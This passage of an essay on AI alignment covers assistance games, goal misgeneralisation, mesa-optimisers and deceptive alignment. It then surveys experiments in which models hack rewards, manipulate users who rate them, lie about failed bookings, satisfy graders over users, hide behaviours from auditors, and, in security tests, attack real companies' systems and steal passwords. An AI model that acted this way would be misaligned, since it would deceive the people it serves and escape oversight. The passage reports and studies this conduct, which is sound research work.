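With b at 25%, the result is 40%, so the robot still builds the tall shape. But a person who wanted the tall shape and thought about the robot's reaction would have put her block on top to avoid doubt. A robot that expects this will take a block beside the stack as a clear request for the wide shape, even if it had thought that shape unlikely.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in games they call action-separable, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies, so the players don't need to reason any further about each other's thinking. The human can then steer the robot towards any goal on its list.

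The method needs a short list of possible goals, because each goal needs a different move. One choice among 20,000 actions couldn't distinguish 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The designer also has to supply the list and the reward for each goal, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. Even then, the robot can misread someone who isn't signalling.

### The same game with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a way to train chatbots with assistance games. The reward parameter would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user who wants that task done and talk with the assistant. Another, given the same description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

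The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because its score would depend on the whole conversation and the user might not explain everything at once. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, since satisfying the user would earn it nothing if the judge found the task unfinished. In programming, tests could replace the judge. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user would never have noticed.

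Training with a simulated user improves on scoring replies by how good they look to a rater, but it still substitutes a written description for what someone wants and a language model for the person. Liu and colleagues found that language models expect people to be more rational than they are, and in Minecraft the overly rational models of humans produced the worst assistants. Training the simulated user on real conversations, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, might reduce this problem.

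If the judge reads only the conversation, an assistant that hides a failed installation can mislead the judge, just as one can mislead the rater in the CUDA example. Running the software would expose the failure, but only in the functions that someone thought to test.

### A written aim

AI companies also write down how they want their models to treat people's wishes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well when their instructions don't cover a situation.

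*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI's and developers' intent counts as well as the user's. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

OpenAI's Model Spec takes a position on some questions that the assistance game leaves open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises models for following instructions only literally, for seeking immediate approval, and equally for privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made.

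For the dieter, this suggests that an assistant could remind her on Friday of what she resolved on Monday, and then order the cake if she still wanted it. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said someone has to supply, and publishing it lets other people object to it. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

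A written aim doesn't determine what training rewards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". Engineers still have to turn the Spec into scores, and those scores can reward a hidden failure even if the Spec clearly forbids it.

Measuring whether a model follows the document raises the same difficulty. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models against an earlier version with 596 short prompts. GPT-5 Thinking graded each conversation using the Model Spec and a note on what compliance would mean in that case. It rated GPT-4o compliant 72% of the time and itself 89%, the highest score. The prompts covered simple, everyday text conversations, so the results can show whether a model talks to people as the document requires. But a grader that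 sees only text can't check whether a program the model reported installing actually runs.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully match the document. Training can lag behind revisions, accidentally teach something that contradicts the document, or miss situations that arise only in wide use. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations that training didn't cover.

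## Why a trained network need not pursue the objective it was trained on

Better scoring would not remove this last problem. Suppose engineers could compute a person's true payoff and train a network on it directly, without relying on raters who see only a log or on a written description of her wishes. The network would learn to earn her a high payoff in training, but it might do this by estimating what she wants and acting on the estimate, or in some other way that works equally well on the training cases.

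### Shah's argument

Rohin Shah thinks highly of assistance games as a framework but doesn't work on them, mainly because he expects powerful AI to come from deep learning. His argument runs as follows:

1. Deep learning is a search over programs. A network's weights define a program, and training adjusts them until the program scores well.
2. The program that training finds does the reasoning, and the search that found it does not.
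3. The safety of an assistance game comes from a particular kind of reasoning, in which the robot stays unsure what people want and becomes surer by watching them. The learned program would have to reason this way.
4. Engineers don't design the learned program. They only constrain what it does on the inputs they use in training.
5. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason like the robot in an assistance game.

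So training a network in an assistance game doesn't ensure that the network reasons like the robot in that game. Few people would dispute this description of deep learning, but it implies only that training could produce the wrong kind of program. Most of the disagreement is about how likely that is.

A hand-written planner doesn't have this gap, because engineers can read the belief over θ and the expected-reward calculation in its code. A trained network has only weights, and none of them are labeled as representing a belief.

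Engineers can also write the search themselves and train only the parts it relies on, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with AssistanceZero. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues think this avoids some of the problem, because training can then select a reward predictor for accurate predictions. Training still doesn't constrain its predictions in unfamiliar situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving a planner's world model can do harm if its reward model is biased, because the planner then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

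### Two assistants in one kitchen

Suppose engineers train a kitchen assistant with 1,000 simulated cooks. Those who want a sandwich start with bread, and those who want soup start with tomatoes. The assistant scores 1 for the right meal and 0 for anything else. Training might produce either of two programs.

One program infers the cook's goal by keeping a probability for each of many meals, including some that no cook in training wanted, and revising the probabilities as it watches. The other copies common patterns, so it finishes a meat sandwich after seeing bread and a soup with meat after seeing tomatoes.

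Both programs serve 998 of the cooks perfectly. The other two are vegetarians, who push the meat aside when the assistant brings it. The inferring program treats this as evidence that they don't want meat and stops bringing it, while the copying program brings it back.

| Program | Average reward in training (0.2% vegetarians) | Average reward in a café where 90% are vegetarians |
|---|---|---|
| infers goals | 1 | 1 |
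| copies patterns | 0.998 | 0.1 |

If training stops once the average reward is within 0.005 of the best possible, training could produce either program. If none of the 1,000 cooks had been a vegetarian, the two programs would have earned the same reward no matter how long training lasted.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Let α be the share of training situations in which pursuing a substitute goal can reduce the true reward, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. Let ε be the margin by which training may fall short of the best score. If α ≤ ε, some policy is good enough to pass training but pursues the substitute goal perfectly after deployment. In the kitchen, α is 0.002 and ε is 0.005, so the condition holds. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training would find such a policy.

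### Goal misgeneralisation

The copying program can make soup without meat. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that term for cases in which a system received correct feedback in training and keeps the abilities it would need for the intended task in a new situation, but behaves as though it had a different goal. An assistant that froze at the sight of an unfamiliar fridge would instead have lost its abilities, and would usually do less harm.

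*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the designers have specified the goal perfectly. This makes it a separate problem from a faulty reward, like the one that taught an assistant to hide failed installations.

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI trained to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. It learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. Once the pandemic starts, she asks for a video call. The AI knows that she would prefer a call, but it reminds her how much she misses the curry and then tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

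This case matters for assistance games because the AI has an accurate estimate of what Alice wants but uses it only to overcome her objections. So finding an accurate estimate of θ inside a network would not show that the network pursues the objective θ describes.

### Learned optimisers

Goal misgeneralisation describes a network's behaviour, and its definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal. Hubinger and colleagues make a stronger hypothesis about what happens inside the network. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by an objective it explicitly represents. A person optimised the shape of a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap is not itself an optimiser because it doesn't search.

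Training is an optimiser, and the network it produces may be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. There are then two objectives, one used by training and one used by the network. With w for the network's weights and π_w for its policy,

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{training}}(\pi_w)\big], \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{network}}(\pi \mid w)\big]$$

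Training selects the weights by how well the policy scores, regardless of the network's objective. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, a network that searches for routes to doors scores the same as one that searches for routes to red things. The two networks behave differently in mazes where the doors are blue.

More informative data may not help. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. A person could work out from the delay that the reward is for the lamp. But a network that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp both press it as often as they can, so training can't distinguish the two networks.

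Hubinger and colleagues also offer a rough model of when training would favour networks that search. Let P be the total optimisation done in training and N the number of situations that each need a different policy. Let x be the amount of search the network does each time, and f(x) the training needed to make it capable of that. Each situation then benefits from

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose each unit of search takes ten units of training to learn, so f(x) = 10x. The total is then P/N + x(1 − 10/N), and learned search increases it when there are more than ten kinds of situation. A household assistant would face far more than ten. Hubinger and colleagues add that people pursue goals, so reasoning about them may require machinery that a network could reuse to pursue goals of its own. An assistance game involves both varied goals and a human to predict, so learned optimisers are likely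 to appear there if this toy model is roughly right.

A learned optimiser could come to satisfy the training objective in several ways. Its own objective might change until it matches the training objective. Or the network might build a model of what training rewards, and its objective might come to point to that model. An assistance game needs a similar pointer to what the person wants.

The network might also model the training objective and comply with it only to avoid modification, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. In their example, a network goes through five rounds, and training can change it only after each of the first two. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the network's objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds,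 it can go to B in the other three. Deceptive alignment requires the network to have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, know what training selects for, and expect the changes to stop.

Hubinger and colleagues think a network must already have a model of the training objective before its own objective can point to it, and by then deception might work just as well. Language models learn a great deal about human wishes from text before anyone trains them with rewards, so their objectives have something to point to from the start. But what they learn also includes much of the knowledge that deception requires.

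### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a network trained with rewards need not seek reward, though people often assume it will. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting it.

In his example, an engineer presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the presses don't strengthen them. If the AI later discovers how the button works, it has no particular reason to seize the button.

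Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue it, because it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

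Turner later noted that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that plan, because a program that searches for actions with high predicted reward uses reward to choose. Turner also now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen thoughts that involve it.

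The three ideas lead to different expectations for a kitchen assistant trained on exactly the right reward:

| Idea | What it implies about the network | What to expect in the café |
|---|---|---|
| goal misgeneralisation | nothing about its internal workings | it may cook competently for the wrong goal |
| learned optimiser | it searches for actions that serve an objective of its own | it may find new ways to reach that objective, or cook well only while training can change it |
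| reward as reinforcement | it has the tendencies that training strengthened | it goes on cooking even if it could raise its score directly |

If Turner is right, giving a network the human's reward in training doesn't give it the human's payoff as a goal. The reward shapes the network, and engineers have to judge the reward by the tendencies it produces.

### Inferring the machine's objective

In an assistance game, the robot infers what a person wants by watching her. Engineers face the same identifiability problem with a robot they have trained, because they have to infer what it pursues from its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's *behavioural objective* as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. A bottle cap's behavioural objective might be a reward of 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else. The greedy explanation of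 the woman who always makes coffee has the same form.

Engineers have some advantages over the robot because they can copy the network, rerun it on any input and examine its weights. But the network may react to signs that someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a hypothesis about a system's alignment verifiable under a given test if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results. If behaviour can depend on anything correlated with testing, whether strategically or just through a lack of robustness, passing a finite test shows only that the system complies under conditions like those of the test. Tests can still find faults and establish bounds on the system's behaviour within the tested range.

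*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that observers can fail to predict an AI's behaviour even when they know its objective. It assumes that the AI maximises expected utility according to its own world-model, and that this model is right about the effects of the AI's decisions in the training environment. In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients with one of two levels of blood pressure. It then moves to patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

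| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either world-model | 40% | 60% |
| Fixed blood pressure, world-model A | 20% | 80% |
| Fixed blood pressure, world-model B | 80% | 40% |

Both world-models fit everything observed in training, but an AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients and one with model B would choose treatment 0. Similarly, the behaviour of the woman who skipped her dental check-up didn't reveal her beliefs.

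The first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. When a treatment simply works or fails and the AI has no other information about the patient, observers can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment d\* if, for some other treatment d,

$$P_d(\text{works}, z) + P_{d^*}(\text{fails}, z) > 1$$

Here z is the condition that the new environment imposes, and the probabilities come from training. Neither term can exceed the frequency of z, so observers cannot rule anything out if z occurs in half the cases or fewer. In the example, z occurs in 40% of cases, and observers can conclude from the data only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

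Other theorems show that observing the AI in several environments narrows the range. If the AI learns that something will change but not how, observers can't rule out any decision, whatever they saw before. Knowing how common each blood pressure level is among the new patients can help, but it isn't enough in the paper's example. Observers also can't tell from behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person from another group would have done equally well. But they can learn a little about the harm it believes it causes. In the example, it might believe that treatment 1 fails anywhere from 0 to 40% of patients whom treatment 0 would have helped.

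All of this assumes that the AI pursues the outcome the observers measure. If it pursues a substitute, and they don't know how the two are related, they can infer nothing from its behaviour about its choices in the new environment. If at least 90% of the cases that are good by the observers' measure are also good by the AI's, the range for treatment 1's advantage is −0.64 to 0.82. These are worst-case limits, and knowing how the AI's world-model works would narrow them.

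### Why the gap may be small

Training may almost never find a program, even if that program would have passed. Neural networks have an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data, and they tend to prefer simple functions. Two rules are simpler than a general method for inferring goals when there are only two meals, but with ten thousand meals the general method may well be simpler than a list of rules, one for each meal.

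Hubinger and colleagues also expect simplicity to favour wrong objectives. A child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, which takes far less computation than working out how the injury would affect its chances of having children in twenty years. Similarly, an assistant that aims to be thanked would need only one simple rule for ten thousand meals.

Broader training helps more directly. If 5% of the simulated cooks were vegetarians, the copying program would average 0.95 and fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest letting an adversary choose the training situations in which the assistant falls furthest short. The adversary would send the copying program only vegetarians, raising its average regret from 0.002 to 1. They prove that a policy within ε of the best result against such an adversary is also within ε of the best value under any later mix of the same situations. The guarantee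 is looser when the policy can't see everything relevant, as in an assistance game, where the goal is hidden.

The engineers still have to create the right situations and reward the assistant correctly in them. Nobody training Alice's scheduler would have thought to include a pandemic. A deceptively aligned network would also behave well in every situation it classified as training.

Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several programs that fit the training data and asking a human when their outputs differ. The outputs of the two kitchen programs would differ as soon as a customer pushed the meat aside. The system would then be uncertain about which program is right, as a robot in an assistance game is uncertain about which reward function is right. But a system that acts only when all its programs give the same output may ask too often to be useful.

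A different reason for optimism is that a network may behave as an assistant without representing a reward at all. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn from text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example shifts the Assistant toward the sort of character who would give that answer. Training on a thousand examples of well-served cooks would make the Assistant more like a helpful cook, who would leave meat out of the meal after seeing someone push it aside.

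Such a network could meet the last condition for a shared payoff, because the character would estimate what the customer wants and act on it, even if no part of the network looked like the engineer's formulas. The same mechanism can also spread faults, so training on answers that only a careless or malicious character would give should make the Assistant behave worse in unrelated tasks. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The network may be a neutral simulator, or it may have aims of its own and play the Assistant to further them.

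### What would separate these positions

Existence proofs and invented examples can't show how far a network's goal usually is from its training objective. Shah and colleagues designed many of their demonstrations to produce goal misgeneralisation, so they call for more systematic work. Researchers could change many features that never varied in training, one at a time, and count how often the network pursues the wrong goal. If the share were small and fell as networks grew, that would support the optimists.

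Researchers could test Turner's claim by offering the kitchen assistant a way to raise its score without cooking, provided the assistant understood the offer. A reward optimiser would accept. Refusal would be weaker evidence than acceptance, because a deceptive network might also refuse if it suspected a test.

Whether a network is an optimiser depends on how it computes its actions, so researchers also have to look inside the network. Suppose they find a quantity in the kitchen assistant that tracks the probability that a customer wants soup. They could raise it from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing anything the assistant sees. If the assistant then started making soup, that would be good evidence that it acts on its estimate of what the customer wants. If it kept making the sandwich, the estimate might serve some other purpose, as it did in Alice's scheduler. Researchers could also change any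 quantity that tracks whether the customers are real, and see whether the assistant still serves them well.

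## Experiments on what trained models pursue

When an experiment finds a trained model working against the person it should serve, the reward may have been faulty, or the model may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The model's behaviour often doesn't show which of these happened.

### Games with the right reward

The clearest examples of models that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward come from simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it dodges enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Another agent earned points only for opening chests with keys, but keys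 were scarce in training and it learned to collect them. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The reward was correct in both games, so the problem was what the agents learned from it. More varied training helped. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin at varying places in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

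Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts reward. The critic predicted a high reward near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. Neither part had learned to value the coin, and the actor didn't act on the critic's estimate.

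These agents learned from pixels and had no prior idea what a coin is for. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave similar small grids to language models without explaining the goal. In one grid, a short cut crosses a hazard. The visible reward includes a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while a hidden score always includes the penalty. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The models preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap does not mean they were cheating only when unsupervised.

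In another grid, where a boat is supposed to complete laps, GPT-5-mini instead stepped back and forth over a single reward tile. It earned 9.43 this way, while a Qwen model that completed laps earned 24.07, so GPT-5-mini wasn't pursuing the visible reward very well either. We can't tell from these results whether a model had the wrong goal or understood the game poorly. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell, as one would expect when the training signal leaves out the hazard.

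### Users who reward the wrong thing

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a signal companies might really use, the thumbs up or down users give a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. In each round, simulated users talked with the model and rated it, and the researchers trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated. They built four settings in which some users give good ratings for bad help.

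| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| a user is tempted to do something harmful | support for doing it | to encourage the user |
| a user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | hiding the failure | to say the booking worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| a user is unsure about trying something harmful | the user tries it and enjoys it | to leave out the drawbacks |
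| a user asks about politics | agreement | to agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the ticket setting, as in the hidden CUDA failure, the user never sees the error.

Not every tempted user wants encouragement, so the researchers made only some of the users in that setting easy to exploit. With just 2% of them exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. So few are enough because the model can earn a higher reward by treating them differently. If a good rating is worth 1 and any other rating 0, sound advice for everyone earns 0.98 on average and encouragement for everyone earns 0.02, but a model that gives each group the response it rates well earns 1. The model told the groups apart using background information about each user, and the effect remained when that information didn't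 describe the exploitable users as gullible.

The model learned to infer something about the person it was talking to, as the robot in an assistance game does, but it used what it inferred to get a better rating. The policy did what the ratings rewarded, but the training signal was wrong because the ratings differed from what was good for the user.

Attempts to repair the signal had mixed results. Adding standard safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data. When another language model filtered out bad conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about the ticket but learned to steer users away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often detected no problem, and the model with 2% exploitable users scored the same as it had before training.

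The model's written reasoning was no more informative. When the researchers let it think before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so anyone who relied on that reasoning would conclude that the model was trying to serve the user.

Williams and colleagues didn't tell the model to manipulate anyone, but they chose users whose ratings would reward manipulation, and language models played all the users. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them.

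### Flawed tasks in real training

Newer models also learn from tasks that a program or another model can score, such as writing code that passes tests. These tasks can be faulty, although in principle they avoid the weaknesses of user ratings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports problems in more than 10% of the training environments the company was using for its production models in spring 2026, ranging from tasks a model could cheat on to tasks that were broken.

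In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also begun piling on disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. The disclaimers are a clear case of a wrong reward signal. The notes look more like a habit the model learned on tasks with a reviewer and carried over to tasks without one.

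MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that current agents often cheat, for example by writing the expected test results into their code, and sometimes reason openly about fooling the grader. In one study it cites, agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the cheat as legitimate problem-solving.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody removes the flawed tasks. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real environments that they knew to be open to cheating. The model learned to cheat. In simulated tests, it also broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint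 it was trained from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

Turner argues that training with rewards need not produce an agent that seeks reward. Qi and colleagues' model comes close to what he calls a reward optimiser, because it would take a high score without doing the task. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no high-scoring way to misbehave, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task or tried to preserve itself.

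The training signal was deliberately wrong in this experiment, but that alone doesn't explain why a model that learned to cheat on tasks would also help with bioweapons. The policy learned something more general than the individual cheats, roughly "do whatever scores well". The researchers consider the experiment a plausible stand-in for a real training run without Anthropic's usual precautions. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models have this goal, and none of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly.

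The wider effects of learning to cheat also depend on how the model interprets cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other tests, while those that never learned to cheat did not. But when the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, models that cheated scored almost the same on those tests as models that had never learned to. This fits the idea that training selects a character, since someone who exploits a test with permission may be decent, but someone who does it without permission probably isn't.

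### Following the grader or the user

A model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as a model that does what its user wants whenever the grader and user agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to make the grader and user disagree. In one of their examples, a late training checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after reading a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers.

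The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers computed

$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader likes them}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{user likes them})$$

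Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the model followed the user, the gap would be negative. Both copies have read about comprehensions, so the gap can't be explained by the model using them more just because it has read about them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, whether the opposing party was the user or OpenAI's leadership. Gaps between parties other than the grader stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

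The method was checked on models with known dispositions. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

This test is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a policy satisfy its grader instead of the user. It doesn't show whether o3's rewards were wrong, because a model that learned to satisfy graders would have scored well even if every reward had been correct. Such a model would behave differently from one that learned to serve the user only when the grader rewarded something the user didn't want. The test used checkpoints without safety training, so it is weak evidence about the o3 that people used.

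*Shallow Beliefs* also used invented documents to teach a model that cheating is compatible with being aligned. The model defended this belief in debate and under hostile questioning, but the belief didn't prevent cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour. If beliefs taught this way are shallow, the grader gap may understate how much a model would do for a grader it really believed in.

### Pursuing the task too hard

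None of this shows what deployed models pursue when they do harm. The best-documented cases are four incidents during security tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional network. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Of these incidents, Anthropic was most concerned about the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. But when the investigators reran it from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognize that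 the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue.

The investigators found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, so in that sense the models were doing what someone had asked. But the people who set the tasks didn't want real companies attacked. Claude Opus 4.7 took some account of their wishes. It knew its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it, but it went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

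Here we can't tell whether the training signal was wrong. Anthropic investigated its training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training continued, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time.

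### Requirements that nobody stated

An assistant that works for a person's payoff should treat an instruction as evidence of what the person wants. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents do this. In one example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that just follows the instruction will charge customers twice.

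Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements, all of which an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The simulated user's first instruction covers at most two of them. Eight leading models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with this instruction than with a full specification, and GPT-5.6-Sol had the smallest drop. The gap didn't close even when the models had four attempts and the user complained about the consequences after each failure.

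The measure is strict because a task counts as a success only if the agent meets all five requirements. An agent that met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on 59% of tasks. The models also inferred a good deal, since agents told to treat the instruction as evidence met a share of requirements 16 to 34 percentage points higher than agents told to take it literally.

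The remaining failures don't clearly show a wrong objective. The prompt had already told the agents to look beyond the instruction, and most of those that failed never opened the relevant record, ignored what their own tests printed, or fixed the one reported case without seeing the rule behind it. That looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of interest in what the user needs, though the user is left with the double charge either way.

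*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on 69 kinds of task in running computer systems, varying how clearly the request specifies the action and the target system, and how much damage a mistake could cause. When the target was unclear, agents often acted on the wrong system. Signs that a mistake could do serious damage had only a weak effect on their behavior. In the off-switch game, a robot that might do serious harm has a strong reason to wait for the human, but these agents mostly lacked that caution. These results alone can't show whether training had rewarded guessing.

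### When models ask

Language models can sometimes tell that a request is unclear and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year or country. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases.

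The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at spotting ambiguity than the first figure suggests. Su and Cardie think training teaches models to hide uncertainty by rewarding answers that raters find useful. If so, the training signal is wrong, but they didn't test this explanation. The models are also old by now, and none is newer than the GPT-4.1 generation.

Newer models ask more questions, though they differ widely. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked on 100 sessions of office tasks with important details missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when an agent may already have done much of it based on a wrong guess.

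The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports more encouraging evidence from real use. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. It also asks more on the most demanding tasks, as an assistant should when it is unsure what its user wants. But a model could learn to ask on hard tasks simply because raters like it. None of these studies tests whether the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, which would require comparing how sure it is of a user's wishes with how often it is right.

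### Audits and internal evidence

If a model has an aim that its users don't share, auditors might discover it by questioning the model or examining its internal activity. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

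The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many opening fragments of text, which the test model continued outside the usual chat format. Audits were much easier when the researchers had implanted the behaviour by training on documents that described it rather than on example conversations.

In its audits by conversation, the agent found the hidden behaviour of deferring to users in only 17 of 64 audits, compared with 60 of 64 for concern for animal welfare. Excessive deference is probably hard to notice because it looks like helpfulness.

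The experiment measures how well an auditor can find hidden aims, and a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better. It can't show how often such aims arise by accident, because the researchers trained these models to misbehave and the models' policies therefore match their training signal. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped slightly with some of the models trained on documents, but overall did worse than the best prompting methods. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

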